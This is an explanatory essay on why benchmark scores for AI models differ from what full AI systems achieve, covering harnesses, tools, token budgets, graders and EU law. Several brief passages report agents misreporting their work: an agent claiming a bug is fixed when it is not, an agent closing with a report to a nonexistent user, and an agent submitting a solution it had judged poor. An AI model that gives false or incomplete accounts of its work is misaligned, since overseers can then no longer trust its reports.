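# Why a model's capability score does not tell you what an AI system can do

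## What is the difference between an AI model and an AI system?

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scores 41.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, and that GPT-5.5 Pro scores 57.2% with tools and extra parallel computation. GPT-5.5 Pro is a separate product that runs on the same underlying model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Leaderboards list both results as "GPT-5.5", and the position paper *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability* objects to this practice.

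An AI model is a trained network that takes an input, usually text, and produces an output. An AI system is the model together with the software that runs it, the tools it can call, the computation it may use, its safeguards and the environment it acts on. ChatGPT and coding assistants are systems. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, compares the model to an engine and the system to the complete product around it, and notes that a large share of evaluation research has focused on the model.

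### One bug, from report to verdict

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses as a worked example a website that lets people log in with an empty password field. Suppose a user reports this bug and the site's owner gives the report to a coding agent. An agent is an AI system that works in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next action.

The model only turns input into output, so it cannot open a file by itself. The harness (many papers call it a scaffold) is the software around the model that builds its prompts, manages its memory, runs its tools and handles errors. It puts the bug report into a prompt with instructions and a list of tools. A tool is an operation, such as reading a file, editing one or running the site's tests, that the harness carries out when the model outputs a request for it. The environment is what those actions change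 and what the agent observes in return, here a copy of the site's code and a machine to run it on.

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for office agents, describes the loop in detail. At each turn, the harness builds an observation from the current state of the environment and the history so far. The model reads the observation and produces text and, if it is going to act, an action request, such as a request to read the login code. The harness checks the request and executes it if it is permitted, which may change the environment's state. If the request is forbidden or malformed, the harness blocks it or returns an error. The next turn starts from the new observation. So the agent reads the login code, adds a check for an empty password, runs the tests, sees one fail and edits again. The paper also points out that a model without permission to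 write files cannot do the damage it could do with that permission.

Each turn uses inference compute, which is the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. Evaluators often cap it with a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in word fragments called tokens. An agent that would have found the fix on its fifth edit fails if the budget runs out after the third.

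A trajectory is the full record of an agent's attempt, including the model's text, its actions and their results. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. The trajectory may include the agent's claim that it has fixed the bug even though the site still accepts an empty password.

A grader determines whether an output counts as correct. It can be an answer key, a test program, a person or another model. For the login bug, the grader is mainly a pair of tests, one for an empty password and one for a missing password, and the fix passes only if the site rejects both. Anthropic's example adds a second model that scores the quality of the code and a check that the security log recorded a blocked attempt. Ground truth is the answer treated as correct, and the grader scores the output against it. Here the ground truth is "reject the login", which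 somebody knew before the agent started.

Graders make mistakes even on tasks that are easy to grade. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the task's designers had planned for, but the grader recorded a failure. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found that a working script can fail if the instructions don't say where to put it and the tests look for it in one particular place.

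Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance, for instance by rewriting the prompt, adding a tool or raising the budget. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. If the login bug would take a good engineer 40 minutes, it provides one result at that length, and the evaluator needs many more tasks, short and long, to find the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A time horizon is easy to confuse with an ordinary success rate. For example, OpenAI reports 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal set of coding tasks with a median estimated human time of 20 hours. That figure is the success rate on a fixed set of tasks, not the task length at which the model reaches a chosen success rate.

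### The score as a function

The story of the login bug had six ingredients that could have changed its ending, so the score is a function of six arguments:

S(model, harness, tools, environment, budget, grader)

A published number is the value of S at one point, like a single spot on a surface. The comparison is loose because only the budget varies along a natural scale, while the other inputs are chosen from a set of options.

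Other writers divide the arguments differently. Bisconti and colleagues describe an evaluated system by its model, harness and environment, and count the tools as part of the harness. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the identity of the thing under test (its name, version, architecture and whether it is a fine-tuned variant) from the test conditions, which include the access method, settings, auxiliary tools, inference budget and hardware. The longer list of arguments is useful here because experimenters can vary tools and budget separately, and because the same work can pass one grader and fail another.

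OpenAI's announcement contains enough results on Humanity's Last Exam to see a small patch of the surface.

| Product | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 43.1% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 42.7% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% |

For GPT-5.5, tools alone add 10.8 points and parallel computation alone adds 1.7. Together they add 15.8, 3.3 more than the sum of the separate gains, so nobody could have calculated the combined score from the other three scores. Changing the model from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 adds 1.6 points without tools and 0.1 with them.

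Tools also change the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro is three points ahead of GPT-5.5 without tools and slightly behind it with them, and the older GPT-5.4 Pro has the best score in the table. These differences in ranking are weak evidence, because gaps of a point or so may be noise, and the table doesn't list the tools used, so the models may have had different ones. The 10.8-point gain from tools is much less likely to be noise, but it comes from one benchmark, and tools ought to help with questions that a search or a calculation can answer.

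Evaluators can still measure a model. If they hold the other five arguments fixed and change only the model, the difference in score comes from the model, at that setting. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for offensive hacking, similarly recommends that evaluators report what the model contributes separately from what the whole system achieves. It criticizes evaluations that combine the two into a single number and present it as a measure of the model.

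### What readers take a score to mean

The statement "GPT-5.5 scores 41.4%" describes what OpenAI observed under one protocol, with no tools, a reasoning setting called "xhigh", and a research environment. But people who quote it usually want to know what the model could do at best, or what the product will do for a customer.

An observed score is at most a lower bound on the best a model could do, and only if the grader is sound and the answers have not leaked into the training data. This model's score of 57.2% proves that 41.4% was not its maximum, and nothing suggests that 57.2% is either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that success on a test depends heavily on which examples the evaluators choose and how they ask, which makes it particularly hard to establish that a system lacks an ability. An upper bound would be more useful to anyone worried about a dangerous ability.

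Estimates based on a model alone can overstate or understate the problems of the deployed system. OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 would potentially violate its harassment policy, but expects a lower rate in the real product, which has further safeguards. Singapore AISI warns that a model with strong leaderboard results may still fail once a company combines it with its own data, filters and multi-step workflows. The kind of failure also changes. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy.

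Arithmetic from Anthropic shows how much an agent's success rate can depend on how its attempts are counted. If an agent fixes a given bug in 75% of attempts and makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while the chance that all three work is 0.75³, or about 42%. The 98% figure is relevant when someone or something can recognise a working attempt and keep it, and the 42% figure is relevant when the agent has to succeed all three times.

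### The distinction in European law

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines models and systems separately. An "AI system" is a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A "general-purpose AI model" is a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A "general-purpose AI system" is based on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. A "downstream provider" is a firm that integrates a model into a system, whether the model is its own or someone else's.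 Under these definitions, GPT-5.5 is a model, ChatGPT is a system, and OpenAI provides both.

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to European Commission guidance, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it will usually have some form of interface. Under the Act, adding a chat window can be enough to turn a model into a system, whereas the technical definition above also includes the tools, the budget and the environment.

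Article 3 defines "performance" as the ability of a *system* to achieve its intended purpose. It defines "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks large enough to affect the Union as a whole, as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose *models*. A model has those if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Recording capabilities requires a harness and a budget, but Article 3 does not specify which to use.

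### Where the argument came from

Two short pieces from early 2024 shaped the current argument. In February, a post on the Berkeley AI Research blog discussed "compound AI systems". According to Databricks' *What Are Compound AI Systems?*, the post defined these as systems that tackle AI tasks by combining multiple interacting components. This engineering idea reached policy through work such as a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which suggested that governments consider subsidising safety tests "at a system level" for smaller firms.

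In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about safety in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their best example is the phishing email. The email itself can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline with a link to click. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a developer could only stop the model from writing phishing emails by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse must mainly be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

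The essay's argument is narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents and other failures. They made exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and they saw some use in training models to refuse. A reply in May, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements for either side do not help. Given the essay's exceptions, the two positions are fairly close.

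Neither 2024 piece settles how much a score changes when the system around a model changes, which has to be measured. The claim that scores attributed to models miss what systems can do would be weak if harness, tools and budget shifted every model's score by about the same amount, because the scores would still rank the models correctly and roughly indicate their level. Developers sometimes use results from one setting as evidence about another. OpenAI, for example, generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, and tests Pro separately only where it judges that the extra computation could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed.

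A separate claim about the grader, the function's last argument, is that people can no longer supply the ground truth for some outputs. People could do this for the login bug, but it is already harder for a long research report because, as Anthropic notes, experts may disagree about whether the work is comprehensive, and the correct answer changes as the sources change. In mathematics, OpenAI says that an internal version of GPT-5.5, running in a custom harness, found a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before some kind of order is bound to appear in it. There was no answer key for the proof, and OpenAI cites a check by Lean, a computer program that verifies proofs.

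## How much does more computation at run time change a score?

The budget is the easiest of the six arguments to study because evaluators can raise it step by step while keeping everything else the same. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised the token limit on hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million. Its estimate of the longest task that the best models complete reliably rose from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14. On a set of medical questions, a 600-fold increase in the budget changed the score by less than a point. The effect depends on the task, the model and whether the agent can find out that its answer is wrong.

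### One long attempt or many separate ones

An agent can spend extra tokens on one long attempt, in which it reads its errors and tries something else. Alternatively, the harness can split the tokens among several independent attempts. Researchers call these serial and parallel scaling.

The earlier calculation for three attempts at the login bug works for any number of attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

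1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 5% and k = 20, the chance that all twenty attempts fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

However, on average only one of those twenty answers is correct, so reaching 64% requires a way to pick out the correct one, such as running a test program. The formula also assumes that p is the same for every task. Suppose instead that the 5% average comes from an agent that has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each task in half the benchmark and can never solve the rest. With twenty attempts per task, the agent would solve about 44% of the benchmark, and more attempts could never raise that above 50%.

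No formula gives the gain from extending one long attempt, because each step depends on the steps before it, but independent attempts provide a good baseline. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If an agent makes eleven independent attempts, the odds are ten to one that the best is among the first ten rather than the last. Taking the best of several independent attempts therefore gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At small budgets, several agent systems gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase, so continuing an attempt was better than starting again. They were still improving at 100 million tokens, but by then more slowly than independent attempts would have.

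### What AISI measured

Until late 2025, giving an agent more tokens mostly raised the cost without improving results, because many models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that in tests by AISI and the security company Irregular, recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An average run at AISI's limit cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, although a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each.

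AISI cautioned that the tasks were all about hacking, that the samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the harness. It also cited results from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, which suggested that some software tasks might not show the same pattern.

In June, a larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, all in one simple harness. It also included existing AISI data from two hacking benchmarks. One, with results for ten models, is a set of 71 tasks in which the agent must break into something to find hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, has results for five models and is a simulated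 32-step attack on a company network.

They changed three things at once. They raised the token limit to between 5 million and 30 million on the main benchmarks, compared with 50 million and 100 million in the hacking data. They used context compaction to deal with the limit on how much text a model can take in at one time. Whenever the running text of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier turns and the harness replaced those turns with the summary. They also let the agent submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and a second model ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

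Each agent made five attempts at each task under each of two feedback conditions. In one condition, the harness reported whether the agent's answer was correct (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it earned) and ended the attempt at the first fully correct answer. In the other, the harness reported only that the answer was saved, and the agent had to decide whether to keep working.

The result is a curve of score against tokens. For attempt i, let sᵢ be the best score that the attempt ever reached, which on most of the benchmarks is 1 if any submitted answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. Then, for N attempts,

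Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

S_agg(t) = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ(t)

On a benchmark with right and wrong answers, S_agg(t) is the share of attempts that produced a correct answer within their first t tokens. The curve can never go down, even if an agent later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the condition without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on the medical benchmark, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. A customer who receives only the last answer would get worse results than the curve suggests.

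The table shows the gains from the top of the usual published budget range to the study's limit, averaged over the six models and both feedback conditions. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1M to 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
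| Humanity's Last Exam (no multiple choice) | 100 | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16M to 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The spreads are across models, and McFadyen and colleagues do not state which measure of spread they used. On the first two benchmarks the spread is almost as large as the gain, so the average does not reliably predict how much a particular model will gain. FrontierMath is the weakest evidence in the table because it has only twelve tasks. Each task is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half tasks.

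AISI's own summary of this work gives a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, which seems hard to square with 1.3 and 0.3 points. The difference is mainly in the starting point. The summary counts from 1 million tokens to 10 million, whereas the paper starts from 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, after most of the improvement has already happened. (The summary also doesn't say whether 25% means percentage points or a proportional rise.)

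The figure of 7.3 million tokens overstates what existing practice usually allows. TerminalBench limits time rather than tokens, and the models used 7.3 million tokens in 3.3 hours, the longest limit for any task. The median limit is 15 minutes. The last column of the table suggests that TerminalBench scores were still rising almost as fast as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving at the 10-million-token limit. SWE-Bench Pro scores did flatten, so a limit of 16 million tokens lowers them only a little, while a limit of 1 million lowers them a lot. Readers often can't tell which limit was used. McFadyen and colleagues found no token budget in 42 of the 61 published sources they checked, which is one reason they want evaluators to report the whole curve of scores against tokens.

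### Why it matters whether the agent knows it is wrong

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the agent submit more answers raised its score by 25.2 points over its first-answer score when the harness reported whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not.

McFadyen and colleagues recorded how each attempt ended, which helps to explain the gap. Without feedback, 98% of attempts on this benchmark ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, even though it had millions of tokens left. Only 2% ran out of tokens. With feedback, the word "incorrect" ruled out the current answer and gave the agent a reason to try another, and scores kept rising over the first 12 or 13 submissions.

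Agents on the software benchmarks can run code and see for themselves that something is broken, so outside feedback should add less, and it did. Repeated submission raised scores by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it on SWE-Bench Pro, and by 12.4 and 8.4 on TerminalBench. On FrontierMath, where agents could also run code, the gains were 7.5 and 5.3 points. Apart from Humanity's Last Exam, only SWE-Bench Pro showed a statistically significant effect of feedback on eventual success. HealthBench fits this explanation less well, because its agents had no tools either and feedback still made no significant difference (15.7 points against 12.7). Its agents made 90% of this gain within three answers, so the gain is consistent with the flat result in the table.

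The 25.2 points depend on having an answer key, which nobody with a real open question has. The 9.3 figure is closer to what an ordinary user would get from an agent answering exam-style questions, but even that counts an attempt as successful if the agent found the right answer and then abandoned it. The feedback condition is realistic for code with good tests and for formal proofs.

The same caution applies to parallel attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using a benchmark's full token budget with ten attempts using a tenth of it each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten was right. Ten attempts raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench. The gains were much smaller on TerminalBench (65.7% to 72.0%), FrontierMath (62.5% to 65.3%) and SWE-Bench Pro (67.3% to 70.1%), where an agent needs many tokens before it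 makes progress. Ten short attempts overtook one long one at about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 million to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, the chance of at least one undeserved pass in k attempts is up to 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. McFadyen and colleagues had two stronger models re-mark a sample from Humanity's Last Exam and found that the original grader had accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, ten attempts could inflate the score by at most about half a point, far less than the 18.9 points they observed, and a hundred attempts could inflate it by 4.9 points.

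### Do all models gain equally?

On several benchmarks, a larger token budget helps newer models more than older ones. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens once it had started to solve tasks. On the 71 hacking tasks, the rank correlation between this gain and the model's release date was 0.94, where 1 means that every newer model gained more than every older one. It was 0.60 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, with only six models on each, and close to zero on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

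Where newer models did better, they mostly did so by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. They used fewer tokens on some benchmarks but not on others. They also gained less from splitting the budget into several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. So a small budget tends to hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's, at least in hacking and probably in mathematics and command-line work. This pattern is only an average, though. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark.

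### Longer tasks need more tokens

Time horizons also depend on the token budget. AISI's figures of about 2 and 14 hours are the task lengths at which the frontier models of the time succeed 80% of the time on its hacking tasks. For one recent model, the same change in budget raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Horizons also grew about 60% faster among models released over the past year when AISI measured them at 50 million tokens. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. Growth 60% faster than that would double them about every 2.9 months, but this is only an illustration because AISI's two estimates cover different periods.

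The explanation is that a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one, and compared this with how long the task takes a skilled person. It describes the relationship as a power law,

tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

If the exponent b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice the tokens, and if b is 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many. AISI's examples don't fit either value well. AISI says an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. With b = 1, the tokens should rise about 60-fold between the first two examples, but AISI's wording suggests a rise closer to a thousandfold. AISI described the full analysis as forthcoming. It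 seems safe to conclude that longer tasks need more tokens, but the value of b is much less certain.

Human time is also a rough guide to any single task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), experts' estimates of how long a software bug would take to fix predicted an agent's token use only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.32. On about 11% of the bugs that experts expected to take more than an hour, the agent used fewer tokens than on the average bug expected to take under 15 minutes. These bugs cover a fairly narrow range of lengths, and human time may be a better guide over a wider range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of 228 METR tasks, partly supports this. It found that human time tracks difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

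It is debatable whether a bigger budget for a bigger task should count as buying performance. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that it shouldn't. People also need more hours for bigger projects, and as long as the AI's cost stays a constant fraction of the human cost, the extra tokens are just the work that the task requires. The worrying case is the later part of the curve of performance against compute, where each improvement costs more than the last. In a reply to the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that the early part should be treated separately, and noted that for some models the horizon appears to grow much faster than compute there. The distinction matters more for forecasting costs than for reading a score, because a model whose token limit is below what the task requires will fail either way. An expert would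 need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark built by the research organisation Epoch AI with METR, allows much more computation. The agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code, and on the current leaderboard each attempt may use up to 10 billion tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, passing all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the same work would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. One run on another program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Many software benchmarks limit spending to around $1 to $10 per task, which would have ended both runs near the start. However, the programs are open source, so their original code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI found no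 sign of memorisation for several of the programs that agents rebuilt, but it cannot rule out that memorisation helped.

### The cost of steady gains

If every tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of points, each further gain of that size takes ten times as many tokens as the last. If the trend continued at 6.3 points per tenfold increase, the next six points on Humanity's Last Exam would take 50 million tokens per question, and the six after that would take 500 million.

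Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) criticised how AI companies presented their first reasoning models. Their charts put computation on a logarithmic axis, so gains that require exponentially more computation appear as a straight line and look like healthy progress. Running a model hundreds of times and keeping the best answer produces a similar line, so the line alone is not evidence of a more sophisticated method than brute force. Ord's example was OpenAI's o3, which in its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3.

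That comparison dates from January 2025, and prices have fallen quickly since. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used index falls by a factor of 73 a year. Other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000, so the exact figure is unreliable. But a score that only a government laboratory would pay to reach this year may be within an ordinary budget in two or three years.

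The straight line may not continue either. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the line is an average over tasks, and that on each task a model goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding within a fairly narrow range of budgets. A tenfold increase in budget adds points only if some tasks have their range within that increase. Their approach does let some testing use less computation. They could tell successive generations of models apart with 20 runs of at most 1 million tokens, while the full evaluation takes 535 runs of up to 50 million. But they could not easily predict which new tasks a new model would solve.

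Many curves level off. All six models reached a plateau on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues saw two of the five models level off on The Last Ones. Sonnet 4.5 probably lacked the ability to go further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which covers five models in four domains, longer runs generally helped at first, then stopped helping or made the results worse. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes agents tasked with training other models. About 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, which is within the noise. The agents used the tokens to refine their initial strategy when they needed a different one. METR (2026) suggests that on most tasks today, an agent's score flattens sooner than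 a person's as spending rises.

A plateau shows only that a model stopped improving in a particular set-up. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one basic harness and regard the gains they measured as a conservative lower bound.

### Rules based on training compute

Some rules use the amount of computation spent on training to decide which models need the most oversight. The threshold in the EU AI Act is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Such a threshold works only if training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do, but users can add inference compute after training.

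In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord proposed a rule of thumb for combining the two, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders = orders of pre-training compute + 0.7 × orders of inference compute

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is a factor of ten below the EU threshold. If somebody runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, then under the rule it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP (the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8).

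Ruiloba Portilla tested the idea in a fellowship with the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached a score of 70% with 111,300 inference tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference can replace one of training. This means one order of inference replaces about 0.7 of training, which matches Ord's figure almost exactly. However, the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders. Depending on which figure is used, it takes 14 to 25 times as many tokens to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

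AISI's increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a factor of 20, so at this exchange rate it would raise a score about as much as increasing training compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This comparison is rough because the rate comes from science questions, not hacking. The rate itself is also uncertain because it compares the best-scoring runs of different models rather than the same model at different token budgets, the training compute of most closed models is an estimate, and a token takes less computation from a small model than from a large one.

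This evidence makes the extreme case, a 10²⁴ model that performs like a 10²⁷ one, look doubtful. Scores levelled off as inference budgets grew in every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given budget. The cleanest comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took about nine times as much computation to train. It scored higher at every budget, and on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from extra tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the thresholds are still useful but should allow for the gains from inference. However, the budget at which scores peak has generally grown over time, and the analysis leaves out repeated attempts with a checker, which gave some of the largest gains in AISI's study.

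Developers can also use inference compute during training, by letting a model think for a long time and then training the next model to give the same answers directly. Users then get the better answers without paying for the extra tokens. Ord notes that this computation would count towards the EU threshold, but the threshold triggers oversight only once the developer deploys the model. Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for such a loop are in place, although public data are not enough to tell whether companies are running it.

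Adding inference to the threshold would be difficult because a developer trains a model before anyone uses it, while each user decides separately how much inference to pay for. A combined threshold would therefore have to regulate uses as well as models. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models whose training lets them benefit from large inference budgets, but admits that this is more complicated and leaves fewer clear boundaries. The expense of inference also offers little protection against somebody who cares about only one problem. Ord estimates that a GPT-4-level model could generate trillions of tokens on a single question before the computation became noticeable compared with what its training used.

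## How much do the surrounding software and tools change a score?

In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the higher-scoring run cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. In February 2026, METR compared its own harnesses with two commercial coding products and found no significant difference. Changing the harness can therefore raise the same model's score by 37 points or make no detectable difference. The effect tends to be large when one harness doesn't give the model something it needs, such as its memory or enough time.

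### What a harness controls

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to send back whatever the model needs from earlier calls. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard gets past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved all six levels in a harness that retained its reasoning and compacted old text. An agent that loses its reasoning after every move may have to work out the same rule of the game repeatedly.

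The harness also determines which tools the model has and what information it gets about them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* documents a typical set-up for a benchmark of real software bugs. The model gets a command line, a text editor and a tool for applying patches. The prompt includes an instruction not to modify the tests, because the grader will use the original ones. Without that instruction, an agent might fix the bug but fail the original tests because it sensibly renamed a function in both the code and the tests. Epoch AI also blocks network access and deletes the later history of the code. These choices lower scores, but they prevent an agent from looking up the human fix.

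The way software handles errors can also affect a score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared harnesses on questions that require web searches and file reading. Partway through the study, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that its own client software did not recognise. A failed attempt to fetch a web page then crashed the whole run, when the agent might otherwise have tried another page. Starace patched the software so that the agent received the error as an ordinary tool result, and in a small test some of the crashed attempts could then continue. The problem still ended 314 attempts in the study, all by Anthropic's models.

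Finally, the harness needs a rule for when to stop. Epoch AI's harness tells the model how many tokens it has left after each turn and forces it to submit its current work once it exceeds the limit. Agents can also stop too early. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), GPT-5 often ended its work in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, with a report to a nonexistent user, for instance offering to save the changes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, Opus 4.5 once made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at step four, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that prompting the agents not to give up early would moderately improve their results.

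More features do not always help. *HARBOR* (2026), a paper on automatic harness design, switched eight optional features on and off in the software around GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. The best hand-built configuration used five of the eight.

### When the gap is a time limit

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the harness changes the score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% (presumably percentage points) for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Changes of wording have a smaller effect on simpler tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling settings on a set of science questions, one model's average ranged from 74% to 80%, which was within the noise.

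A larger gap appeared on Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's models in Codex and in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own general-purpose harness. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, and GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. Buchanan, Linderman and Re reported a largest gap of 29.9 points in an earlier abstract of the paper.

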